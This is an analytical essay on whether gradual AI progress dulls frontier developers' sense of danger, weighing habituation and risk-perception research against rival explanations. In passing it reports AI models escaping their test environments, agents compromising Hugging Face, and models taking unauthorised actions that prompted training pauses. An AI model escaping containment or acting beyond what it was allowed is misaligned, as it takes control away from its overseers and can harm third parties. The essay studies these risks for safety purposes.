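# How gradual capability growth may erode risk perception inside AI developers

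## The claim that gradual progress dulls developers' sense of danger

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their employees work with each new model before the public does and make most of the decisions about how to test it, whether to release it and which safeguards to add. Those decisions depend partly on risk perception, a person's judgement or feeling of how dangerous something is. Perceived danger may fall because the danger itself has fallen, or because good evidence shows that it was smaller than it looked. Erosion of risk perception is a fall in perceived danger that the evidence does not justify.

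One hypothesis holds that the ordinary course of AI development produces such erosion. Written out as a causal chain, it runs:

1. Stronger models arrive in small steps.
2. Staff use each model daily, so that each step soon becomes part of ordinary work.
3. Because of 1 and 2, perceived danger falls, or fails to rise as capabilities grow.
4. Because of 3, decisions on testing, release and safeguards loosen.

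The hypothesis claims that gradual improvement in models makes staff calmer, and that this calm leads companies to relax their rules. All three changes could occur and the hypothesis would still be false if staff had grown calmer because of a run of good test results, or if companies had relaxed their rules because a rival was about to release a model.

Risk perception can also erode when it merely fails to rise. Suppose an engineer rated the danger of a 2024 model at 3 out of 10 and gives a far more capable 2026 model the same rating. In 2024, the engineer would have given the newer model's abilities, say, a 7. If nothing learned since then explains the difference, the engineer's sense of the danger those abilities pose has eroded.

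The boiling-frog story, in which a frog sits still in slowly heated water until it cooks, is a metaphor for this kind of failure. Real frogs become more and more active as the water warms by about 1 °C a minute and escape if they can, according to the zoologist Victor Hutchison. Another name for the failure is creeping normality, in which people accept a large change because it happens in small steps. Jared Diamond used the idea in *Collapse* (2005) to explain how the Easter Islanders could have cut down their last trees, but neither the frog story nor the term is evidence about AI developers.

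*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI developers. They argue that each generation of models deployed without catastrophe loosens the implicit safety baseline for the next, so stricter standards become harder to argue for just as capabilities increase. They describe their contribution as conceptual, and it concerns organisations. A company's standards could drift this way even if everyone in it stayed frightened. The four-step chain is a more specific claim, that uneventful releases dull people's sense of danger, which then leads to looser decisions.

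### How staff meet a new model

During training, engineers save and test copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints or snapshots. At some point the company opens a version to its own staff. After further safety tests, it writes a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risk judgements) and then usually releases the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the same process into research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), closely monitored internal deployment, and external deployment.

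According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model of early 2026, Anthropic saw early signs in training that the model would be very strong. Before opening an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time, to check whether the model might act against its developers' intentions. The system card followed on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a reader's summary of it. Staff therefore had the model for six weeks before outsiders could read about it, and even then Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

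Capabilities sometimes grow in large steps. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capabilities than most of its earlier releases, which is a problem for step 1 of the chain. Employees also see the same progress at different intervals. A researcher who tests every snapshot sees many small increments, while a colleague in the legal department may see the whole change at once when internal access opens.

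Daily use can also expose problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen.

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, so their release decisions do not rest on impressions alone. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the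 risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes emerging legislation that treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

A threshold set in advance should not move as developers' sense of danger changes, but people still have to judge whether a model has crossed it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can also reject the recommendations of its own safety advisory group. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. More generally, the model scored so high on many of the company's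 most objective tests that they were no longer very informative. The remaining evidence included reports from internal users, which Anthropic calls inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. If people who use a model every day become less alert to its risks, that change can affect the formal decision through their reports.

### Feeling, stated probability and action

The claim conflates three things that can change independently: how alarmed a person feels, the probability of harm they would state if asked, and what they do.

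Marta, a hypothetical engineer, tests models for a frontier developer. In January, a new snapshot breaks out of its test environment while she is watching, and she sleeps badly that week. When her team lead asks the team how likely the company's models are to cause a major disaster within ten years, she writes 10 percent. By July, she has worked with five later snapshots, and two of them have broken out in the same way. She logs the latest escape and feels nothing in particular. When the team lead repeats the question, she writes 10 percent again.

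Her alarm has faded, but her stated probability is still 10 percent. It is harder to tell whether her judgement has held up, because she may have thought the question through again or just repeated the answer she remembered giving in January. If the later escapes came from stronger models, they are, if anything, reasons for a higher number, so she could be wrong to have left it unchanged.

If the company's procedure requires stopping every test run after an escape, and Marta does so, her calm does no harm and may help her work carefully. If the procedure lets her decide whether an escape is worth reporting to her superiors, then her alarm in January prompted her to report it in a way that the 10 percent figure does not. The hypothesis is most worrying where the rules leave a lot to discretion, because action then depends on feeling.

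Different signs of how much danger developers perceive can also conflict in real cases. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, was "quite positive" about the alignment of current models but still very worried about future ones. A survey limited to the model now in use would have recorded only his reassurance. In The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*, Hubinger, by then the company's alignment lead, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who gives that estimate and keeps working at a frontier developer has not obviously lost any sense of danger, and may think that safety work inside the company is the best response to it. Continued work on stronger models is therefore weak evidence of low perceived danger. OpenAI's *Frontier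 Governance Framework* describes how the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from several kinds of risk, including cyber offence and loss of control. Such official estimates are weak evidence of how worried employees feel, because the two can differ in either direction.

### Rival explanations

Calm staff, or loosened safeguards, have other possible causes.

Staff may be calmer because they know more. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's finding that these claims did not hold up. An employee who had feared that the model was about to accelerate AI research was then justified in fearing it less. But how far such reassurance is justified depends on the quality of the checks. In the same system card, Anthropic admitted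 that oversights it discovered late in testing had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

A workforce can also grow calmer without anyone in it changing their mind. If five employees put the chance of disaster at 20 percent and five put it at 2 percent, the average is 11 percent. If three of the worried ones resign, the average among those who remain drops to about 7 percent. Such departures do happen. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported on experts at leading companies who had quit in protest or gone public with grave concerns. The result may be just as bad for the public as if employees' sense of risk had eroded, since the people who make the decisions are on average less worried than before. But the remedy would be different, because the company would need to keep or listen to the people who leave rather than correct anyone's perception.

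Commercial pressure can lead developers to follow a course they still think is dangerous, because a competitor will otherwise get there first. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. In the same period, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Given the pauses, the new training run is poor evidence that OpenAI had stopped worrying.

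Developers' concern may instead have been rising. A response can weaken as a stimulus is repeated, which psychologists call habituation, but repeated or intense stimulation can also strengthen it, which they call sensitisation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described OpenAI pausing parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one senior insider became more concerned after long exposure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that in September Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, wrote of asking "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Earlier, in May 2023, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about risk and said he now expected general AI sooner than he once had, as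 Fortune (2026) recounts.

These processes can occur together. The same employee could stop noticing small misbehaviours, be alarmed by a break-in, and still ship on schedule because the company needs the revenue.

### What would count for and against the hypothesis

Each explanation leads one to expect a somewhat different pattern, both in individuals and in the timing of decisions.

| Explanation | One person's perceived danger over time | Safeguards |
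|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Falls with exposure, without new evidence of safety | Loosen after quiet stretches |
| Warranted learning | Falls after particular reassuring findings | Loosen after those findings, tighten after bad ones |
| Departure of the most worried | Stays the same; only the average falls | Loosen after the departures |
| Commercial pressure | Stays the same or rises | Loosen when rivals release |
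| Rising concern | Rises, perhaps sharply after incidents | Tighten, unless pressure prevents it |

The best evidence that risk perception had eroded would come from asking the same employees the same questions over several generations of models, both about how they feel about the danger and how large they estimate it to be. If perceived danger fell most among the heaviest users and stayed high among colleagues who had read the same test results but hardly used the models, exposure would be the likely cause. Employees' old predictions could also provide evidence. An employee might have written in 2024 that a model able to break into well-defended networks would call for a halt, but treat such a model as routine in 2026. If the employee can't explain what they learned in between to justify the change, it looks like erosion.

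A finding that the heaviest users are the most worried would count against the hypothesis, as would a finding that people who have grown calmer can point to specific results that made them so. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees at several frontier companies think their executives are out of touch with the severity of the risks. If those employees use the models more than the executives do, then the heavier users are more worried in this case. But people who talk to journalists are not a random sample of the staff, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

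When concern among staff rises, defenders of the hypothesis can always reply that it has risen less than it should have. That may be true, but it is a claim about erosion only if somebody can establish, independently of the staff's own reactions, how much concern the evidence warranted. Otherwise no observation could count against the hypothesis.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the public record, including departures and revised safety policies, fits both learning and drift. They propose a partial test in which revisions to safety policies should follow new safety information if developers are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. The test is useful, but it does not isolate the erosion of risk perception, because a company with thoroughly alarmed staff and executives afraid of losing the race would also revise its policies after a rival's release. Distinguishing erosion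 from competitive pressure requires some measure of what people inside the company thought at the time.

When Mythos Preview proved an unusually large jump in capability, Anthropic added a review it had never held before. This would be expected if people notice large steps and miss small ones, but also if they respond sensibly to the size of a risk. Small steps are more informative. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, later models in the same series, Anthropic reported cyber abilities that met or exceeded those of the predecessor, Mythos 5. Yet Fable 5.1 apparently permits some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked and another model, Opus 5, already permitted. Anthropic may have learned from Opus 5 that this helps defenders and gives attackers little, or it may have loosened its standard mainly because Opus 5 already allowed it.

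## Familiarity and perceived risk

Daily use makes a model familiar, and people often assume that familiar dangers are less frightening. If that held for AI models, familiarity alone could explain how step 2 of the chain leads to step 3. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared how people perceive familiar and unfamiliar hazards, mostly with a set of survey methods called the psychometric paradigm. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others developed it to explain why people are extremely averse to some hazards and indifferent to others, and why experts often disagree with the public.

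### From ratings to a map of hazards

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues collected judgements of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and vaccinations. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) describes how participants gave the item with the lowest overall risk a 10 and rated the rest in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

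Participants also rated every hazard on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it causes harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far people can control it, how familiar it is, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Averaging the answers across participants produces a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each characteristic. Many of the characteristics are correlated. For instance, hazards that people face voluntarily also tend to be rated as controllable and well known. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the nine characteristics with a few factors, each a weighted sum of the original ratings, that preserve as much as possible of the variation among hazards. Rotation then adjusts the weights so that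 each characteristic counts heavily towards one factor and little towards the others. For example, *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers* (Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of miners, calculated a hazard's dread score as 0.91 times its rating for dread, plus 0.85 times immediacy, plus 0.82 times each of control and catastrophic potential.

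Two factors were enough to describe the 30 hazards. Dread risk covers hazards that are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and feared. Unknown risk covers those that are new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported a larger study, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, that produced the same two factors. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1986) maps hazards with these factors as axes, placing nuclear reactors and DNA technology high on both and bicycles low on both. Microwave ovens were unknown but not dreaded, while large dams and commercial aviation were dreaded but well known.

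Familiarity is part of the unknown factor, but lay people's perceived risk mostly follows dread, as does how strictly they want a hazard regulated. So if engineers get used to a model and nothing else changes, AI's score on the unknown factor should fall while its dread score stays the same. People still dreaded dams when Slovic and his colleagues ran their surveys, even though dams had been familiar for a very long time.

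### Differences between hazards, between people and over time

The following correlations with perceived risk come from Slovic and colleagues. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Characteristic | Across 30 hazards | Across people, average for the 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | .05 | −.09 | −.01 |
| Catastrophic potential | .30 | .11 | .32 |
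| Dread | .68 | .19 | .24 |
| Severity of consequences | .71 | .26 | .37 |

Across the 30 hazards, dread accounts for 46 percent of the variation in average perceived risk, and familiarity accounts for less than 1 percent. These percentages are the squares of each variable's correlation with perceived risk.

But those figures compare different hazards. They show that people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, not whether someone who works at a nuclear plant for ten years becomes less afraid of nuclear power. Gardner and colleagues pointed out in 1982 that a relationship found across hazards need not hold across people judging a single hazard. According to Slovic and colleagues, Gardner's team surveyed 367 people about nuclear power alone, choosing groups likely to disagree, such as members of the Sierra Club (an environmental organisation), students, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers,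 and found many of the same relationships.

Slovic and his colleagues then reanalysed the answers of 95 lay people, taking one hazard at a time. People who found a hazard more familiar had almost no tendency to rate it as less risky (the average correlation was −.09). Dread still predicted perceived risk, though much more weakly than it did in comparisons across hazards.

Some of this weakness comes from the method. Careless answers tend to cancel out when researchers average over 95 people, but they add noise when researchers compare individuals. People also use rating scales differently. And if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain who fears it most. The true relationship between familiarity and perceived risk could therefore be somewhat stronger than −.09.

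Even a strong correlation across people between using AI and fearing it less would not show that anyone's fear had fallen. Suppose that in January one engineer, Amir, rates the danger of AI at 3 out of 10 and another, Beth, rates it at 8. Amir then takes a job in which he uses a new model every day, while Beth takes one in which she hardly touches it. Neither has changed their rating by July, but a survey that month would show that the heavy user is much less worried. The survey results would be the same if both had started at 8 and Amir's rating had fallen to 3 after six months of daily use.

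### People who live or work with a hazard

Miners are a closer comparison with AI developers than the general public is, because they face their hazards every working day. Alrawad and colleagues collected 345 usable questionnaires from workers at two phosphate mines in Jordan and Egypt, who rated eight hazards, including dust, explosives and landslides. Dread and unknown risk were again the two factors, together accounting for about 73 percent of the variance in the ratings of the hazards' characteristics. The two-factor map therefore seems to apply to people who work with danger as well as to the public.

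The miners showed little sign of seeing familiar hazards as safer. They rated occupational disease as the greatest risk, with an average of 4.08, and noise and vibration as the smallest, with 3.15, a gap of about one standard deviation. Noise and vibration were among the hazards they found least familiar, so they should have seemed riskier if familiarity reduced perceived risk. Immediacy, catastrophic potential and dread best predicted an individual miner's perceived risk and explained more than 35 percent of the variance.

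This is weak evidence about change over time, because each miner answered only once. About 87 percent had less than five years of experience, which left few veterans to compare with newcomers. Self-selection may also have skewed the results, since the survey missed miners who had become frightened enough to quit, and people who feared mines from the start presumably looked for other work. The nuclear engineers in Gardner's sample may have selected themselves in the same way, since someone who thinks reactors are very dangerous is unlikely to train to run them.

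People who live near a hazard do not necessarily stop worrying about it either. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) cites studies of hurricanes and cyclones in which the public's perceptions often agreed with experts' assessments, especially in high-risk areas. This agreement is more striking because the most fearful residents may have moved away. However, hurricanes return often enough to remind people of the damage they can do. No AI catastrophe has yet happened to remind developers in the same way, so residents of hurricane zones are a poor guide to how developers respond to that danger.

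Repeated surveys come closer to measuring change. Slovic's group collected a large set of ratings in 1978 and 1979, and a repeat survey in 1987 gave similar results. Technologies such as nuclear power had become more familiar by then, but the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 could have offset any calming effect. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to survey the same people from before their first exposure, and keep surveying those who leave.

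### Experts, employers and responsibility

Frontier developers' staff are also experts, and expertise might lower perceived risk for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Slovic and colleagues asked four groups to rank the 30 hazards by perceived risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. But the experts ranked X-rays seventh, higher than the three lay groups, which ranked them between seventeenth and twenty-fourth.

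*Rating the Risks* suggests that experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing, because their ratings closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths. Their ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, including familiarity. Lay ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. When lay people rated nuclear power, they were thinking about disasters. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than 25 percent expected 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident.

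If AI developers judged danger as these experts did, their ratings would follow the expected number of deaths, and getting used to a model would not affect them. But the experts could look up how many people die in car crashes, and no such figures exist for deaths caused by an AI system escaping human control. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that invalid probability judgements are common where experts lack background data or feedback on outcomes. Anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe lacks both, so developers may have to rely on the same impressions as everyone else.

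Researchers have also challenged the contrast between objective experts and emotional lay people. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine empirical studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately than lay people. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones confounded expertise with social and demographic differences that also correlate with perceived risk. When Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, compared insurance underwriters with students, they could find only one earlier test of accuracy, which used a mixed group of 15 experts.

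Another criticism is more directly relevant to AI companies. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg argues that experts perceive most risks much as the public does, but rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller. In a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, summarised in CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), specialists in nuclear waste and ionising radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but rated the risk from radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as high as the public did. General familiarity with radiation can't explain this difference, because it should have lowered both ratings. Responsibility for nuclear technology may have made the specialists too relaxed about it, but they may also have been right about both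 nuclear technology and radon.

Employers make a difference too. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared toxicologists with the public. The first survey covered 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, according to a shorter version of the paper by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general can predict effects on human health. But when told that a test showed a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident than the other toxicologists that the result applied to humans.

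This last finding is the most worrying for AI companies, which rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer's staff might likewise trust their evaluations in general but doubt those that suggest a model is unsafe. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, also found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than academics did. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, gender and worldview.

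None of these surveys shows whether working in industry changes people's views or attracts people who already hold them. Industry toxicologists may also know more about their own products. Similarly, a survey finding that AI developers' employees are less worried than outside experts would not by itself be evidence that their perception of risk had eroded. Some employees could have rated the danger as low since their first day at work. Being responsible for a model could also lower someone's rating before the model became familiar.

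### Where AI falls on the map

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Survey ratings broadly support this description. For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital hazards, including malware, identity theft and generative AI. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk.

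Generative AI's position did not make it seem especially risky. Respondents rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards, and rated malware and password theft near the top of the scale despite moderate dread. For each hazard, people who dreaded it more rated it as riskier, and unknown risk mattered little. Dread therefore predicted perceived risk across people, but not across hazards as it had in the American surveys. With only seven hazards, one unusual case can change the comparison across them. The questionnaire also defined generative AI as a tool for making text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, so respondents were unlikely to be thinking of the loss of control that worries many AI researchers.

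The IT workers considered themselves less exposed to cyber threats than other people of the same age and expertise. This optimism was stronger among them than among workers in other fields, by a fairly large 0.73 standard deviations. This could mean that working closely with technology breeds complacency, but some of their confidence may have been justified, because they also reported more careful security habits, by 0.57 standard deviations.

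Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant judged 15 scenarios drawn from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. The experts thought the scenarios more likely to come true but less risky. In their overall opinions, they also gave risks about a third as much weight as benefits, while the public gave risks about half as much. Employment at an AI company cannot explain the gap because the experts were academics, but it could reflect their greater knowledge, their longer exposure to AI or the kind of person who chooses to study it. The analysis used ratings of personal risk, and an expert may feel personally safe while worrying about society.

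None of these surveys can show how an individual's view of AI develops. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, identifies familiarity as a key factor but notes a lack of systematic research on how perceptions form.

### What to expect from people who use AI every day

Suppose an engineer who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe spends a year working with a series of new models. The psychometric account implies that she will come to see AI as less new and better understood but will dread it about as much as before, so her overall perceived risk should hardly change. Sjöberg would also expect little change, because he found that novelty contributes little to perceived risk. This is a problem for the simplest version of the erosion hypothesis, in which familiarity alone lowers perceived risk.

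Daily work could also reduce her dread by making her feel more in control of the models, since she starts, stops and corrects them many times a day. She could feel this whether or not she could control a model that resisted her. In the original map, controllability belongs to the dread factor, so a stronger feeling of control would lower AI's position on that axis. The retest in *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) makes this less certain. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences still belonged together, but for half of the risks, controllability and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

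A model's usefulness might also reassure the engineers who work on it. Brauner and colleagues describe a common pattern in which people see highly useful technologies as safer. If an engineer worries less about a model because it writes good code, her sense of risk has eroded, since good code is not evidence that the model is safe. However, Slovic and colleagues found little systematic relationship between perceived risks and benefits across the 30 hazards they studied.

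Familiarity may have its largest effect on how people interpret accidents. Slovic and his colleagues asked 21 women to judge ten hypothetical accidents. In one, a bus skids on ice and kills 27 people, which reveals little new about buses. In another, a partial reactor meltdown kills one person, which suggests that engineers do not understand the technology well enough. The women found accidents like the meltdown more worrying and wanted more effort spent on preventing a recurrence. The number of deaths made no difference to either judgement.

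In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly a small accident involving each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated .58 with dread and .71 with unknown risk, so dread accounted for about a third of their variation and unknown risk for about half. Familiarity hardly predicts how risky a hazard seems, but it is part of the unknown-risk factor, which strongly predicts whether an accident will alarm people.

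This was again a comparison between hazards, and it may not hold for one person over time. *Between AI fear and digital agency* reports a generative AI experiment that loosely fits the pattern. Prompting people to think about AI-generated political content raised their sensitivity to risk, especially if they knew little about AI. The researchers suggest that experienced users may underestimate the threat out of overconfidence, though these users may already have taken it into account. If the pattern does hold over time, an engineer could go on putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent while reacting to a model's latest escape from a test environment as an ordinary accident.

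## Habituation to repeated and slowly rising threats

In habituation experiments, researchers present a stimulus many times to the same animal or person and record each response. These records can show how responses to the same hazard change with repeated exposure, which surveys that compare hazards, or compare people at a single moment, cannot show. In a few experiments, the stimulus also grows stronger in small steps, much as models become more capable in step 1 of the chain.

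Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, illustrate habituation with a cat that turns its head when a bell rings. As the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn once more. This return of a habituated response after a different or stronger stimulus is called dishabituation. It shows the cat had not gone deaf or become too tired to move.

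### The standard properties

In 1966, Thompson and Spencer reviewed experiments on many species and listed nine properties of habituation:

1. Repetition weakens the response, usually quickly at first and then more slowly.
2. The response tends to recover if the stimulus stays away for a while (spontaneous recovery).
3. After several rounds of habituation and recovery, habituation sets in faster.
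4. Frequent stimuli produce faster or stronger habituation than infrequent ones.
5. Weak stimuli produce faster or stronger habituation than strong ones, which may produce none.
6. Further repetition after the response has disappeared delays its recovery.
7. Habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar stimuli.
8. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response (dishabituation).
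9. The restoring stimulus also loses its effect when it is repeated.

The list has held up well. Rankin and colleagues (2009) reviewed it in *Habituation revisited*, substantially changing only a few of the properties and adding one about long-term habituation.

Marta, the hypothetical engineer, slept badly after a model first broke out of its test environment but felt nothing by the third escape, which fits the first property. If she had habituated, the other properties imply that her alarm should return somewhat after a long holiday, fade faster with the next model, and be weaker for other failures that resemble an escape.

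However, a habituated response does not always recover after a break from the threat. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, an experiment on mice, habituated animals froze at a visual threat in 5 of 19 trials on the day of training and in 8 of 21 trials a week later. The difference was not significant. Mice without the training froze more at every point. A few weeks away from a model might therefore do little to restore an engineer's alarm.

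Strong stimuli can produce more habituation than the fifth property, on intensity, seems to suggest. Animals keep responding to a strong stimulus for longer while it repeats, but when Davis and Wagner (1968) later tested all the animals with a tone of the same intensity, those that had heard strong tones had habituated more. Davis (1970) found something similar for timing. Rats' startle fell faster while tones came in quick succession, but tones at longer intervals left a greater decrease when he later tested all the rats at the same interval. So the months between model releases need not prevent habituation, although no startle experiment has spaced tones months apart.

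### Habituation against sensitisation

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which is called sensitisation. Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed in *Habituation* that a repeated stimulus triggers both habituation and sensitisation, that the two processes develop independently, and that the observed response is their net result.

Suppose a loud tone at first produces a startle of 10 on some scale. After many repetitions, habituation has lowered the startle by 5 points and sensitisation has raised it by 4, so the animal still startles at 9 and seems to have barely habituated. Sensitisation may fade sooner than habituation. If only habituation remains the next day, the same tone will produce a startle of 5. This would explain why strong tones appear to cause little habituation during an experiment but a lot in a later test.

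Because the theory allows responses to rise, fall or stay the same, it can fit almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand how strong each process will be. This weakness matters for any use of the theory outside the laboratory. Hall and Rodríguez (2017), in *Habituation and Conditioning*, also object that its account of habituation does little more than restate that repeated stimuli lose their effect. They describe Sokolov's alternative theory, in which the brain builds a model of what it has already met and stops responding to whatever matches. On that view, a slowly changing threat could escape notice because it always nearly matches the last version, which is close to the idea of a moving standard of comparison.

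### Tones that grow louder

Davis and Wagner tested the effect of gradual increase directly in *Habituation of the startle response under an incremental sequence of stimulus intensities* (1969). In their second experiment, which used 48 rats, one group heard tones that rose from 83 to 118 decibels in 2.5-decibel steps. Other rats heard tones in random order or at a constant level. When the researchers then played a 120-decibel tone, the rats that had heard the rising series startled less than the others.

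Decibels are logarithmic, so each 2.5-decibel step multiplied the sound's power by about 1.8, and the whole series multiplied it by more than 3,000. The series stopped short of 120 decibels, the level of the final tone, so the rats had not simply become used to that tone.

The comparison with random order is the most relevant to gradual progress. Both groups heard loud and soft tones, but only one heard them in steadily rising order, and that group ended up calmer. According to the dual-process theory, no tone in the rising series was much louder than the one before, so the series did little to sensitise the rats, while habituation to each level carried over to the next. The result is not independent evidence for the theory, since Davis and Egger report that the 1969 results were one of the reasons Groves and Thompson proposed it.

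The effect also appears in people. In *Habituation of the eyeblink response in humans*, Ponce, Quintana and colleagues (2011) played 110 brief tones to two groups that had blinked about equally strongly at the start. One group heard every tone at 90 decibels. The other started at 60 decibels and rose to 90 in steps of 3. This second group first reached 90 decibels in the last ten trials, and in those trials it blinked significantly less than the first group, which had already heard the 90-decibel tone 100 times.

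Ponce and colleagues note that studies of autonomic responses in humans, such as changes in heart rate or sweating, have not shown a clear advantage for gradual increase. These responses are closer to fear than a blink is. The startle reflex takes about eight milliseconds in rats, which leaves no time to judge danger. The tone experiments therefore show that a smoothly rising series of sounds can dull a reflex more than the same sounds in another order. This makes it conceivable, but not likely on its own, that the same holds for alarm at AI systems.

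### Walking a virtual plank

In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) came closer to risk perception by studying what people felt and did when they seemed to be in danger. They recruited 160 people, with an average age of about 22, and lost one to an equipment fault. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and rode a virtual lift 15 times to a plank several hundred feet above the ground. A real plank lay in the same position on the laboratory floor.

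Before each trip, participants rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10. At the top, they had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked. The researchers measured risk-taking as the farthest point a participant reached on the roughly 5.5-metre plank, and counted stepping off as the maximum.

Participants walked 0.25 standard deviations farther per trial, counting only the trials up to each participant's first maximum. Anxiety and excitement each fell by about 0.06 standard deviations per trial, or roughly 0.8 over the whole session. Participants whose anxiety fell faster also tended to increase their risk-taking faster (standardised coefficient −0.249), as did those whose excitement fell faster (−0.177). Anxiety before the first trip made no difference to how quickly participants became bolder, and the researchers found no credible evidence that a generally anxious temperament did.

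A coefficient of −0.249 is modest, since differences in how fast anxiety fell account for only about 6 percent of the variation in how fast risk-taking grew.

Something about the height, rather than a lack of practice at walking on planks, held people back at first, and its effect later faded. When Haj-Ali and colleagues put the virtual plank at ground level for 30 other people, 29 reached the end on their first attempt, compared with only 8 of the 159 people in the main experiment.

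Declining fear may have led people to take more risk, but the result is correlational, and the researchers did not preregister the study. They acknowledge that a third factor could explain both trends. They think it less likely that taking more risk lowered people's anxiety, but this seems quite plausible, because someone who walks to the end of the plank unharmed has a reason to be less anxious next time. Exposure therapy, which the researchers discuss, relies on people facing what they fear.

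The participants were safe and knew it, which is a more serious problem for the erosion hypothesis. Just under half of them stepped off the plank at least once and found that a virtual fall does not hurt. The evidence fully justified their growing calm, so their risk perception had not eroded. The experiment shows that feelings of danger can fade within about 15 minutes of exposure and that behaviour changes with them, but it did not test whether people also become calm when the danger is real or growing.

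Haj-Ali and colleagues also did not ask participants in the main experiment how likely they were to get hurt. They measured feeling and action, but not stated probability, the remaining part of the distinction drawn with Marta.

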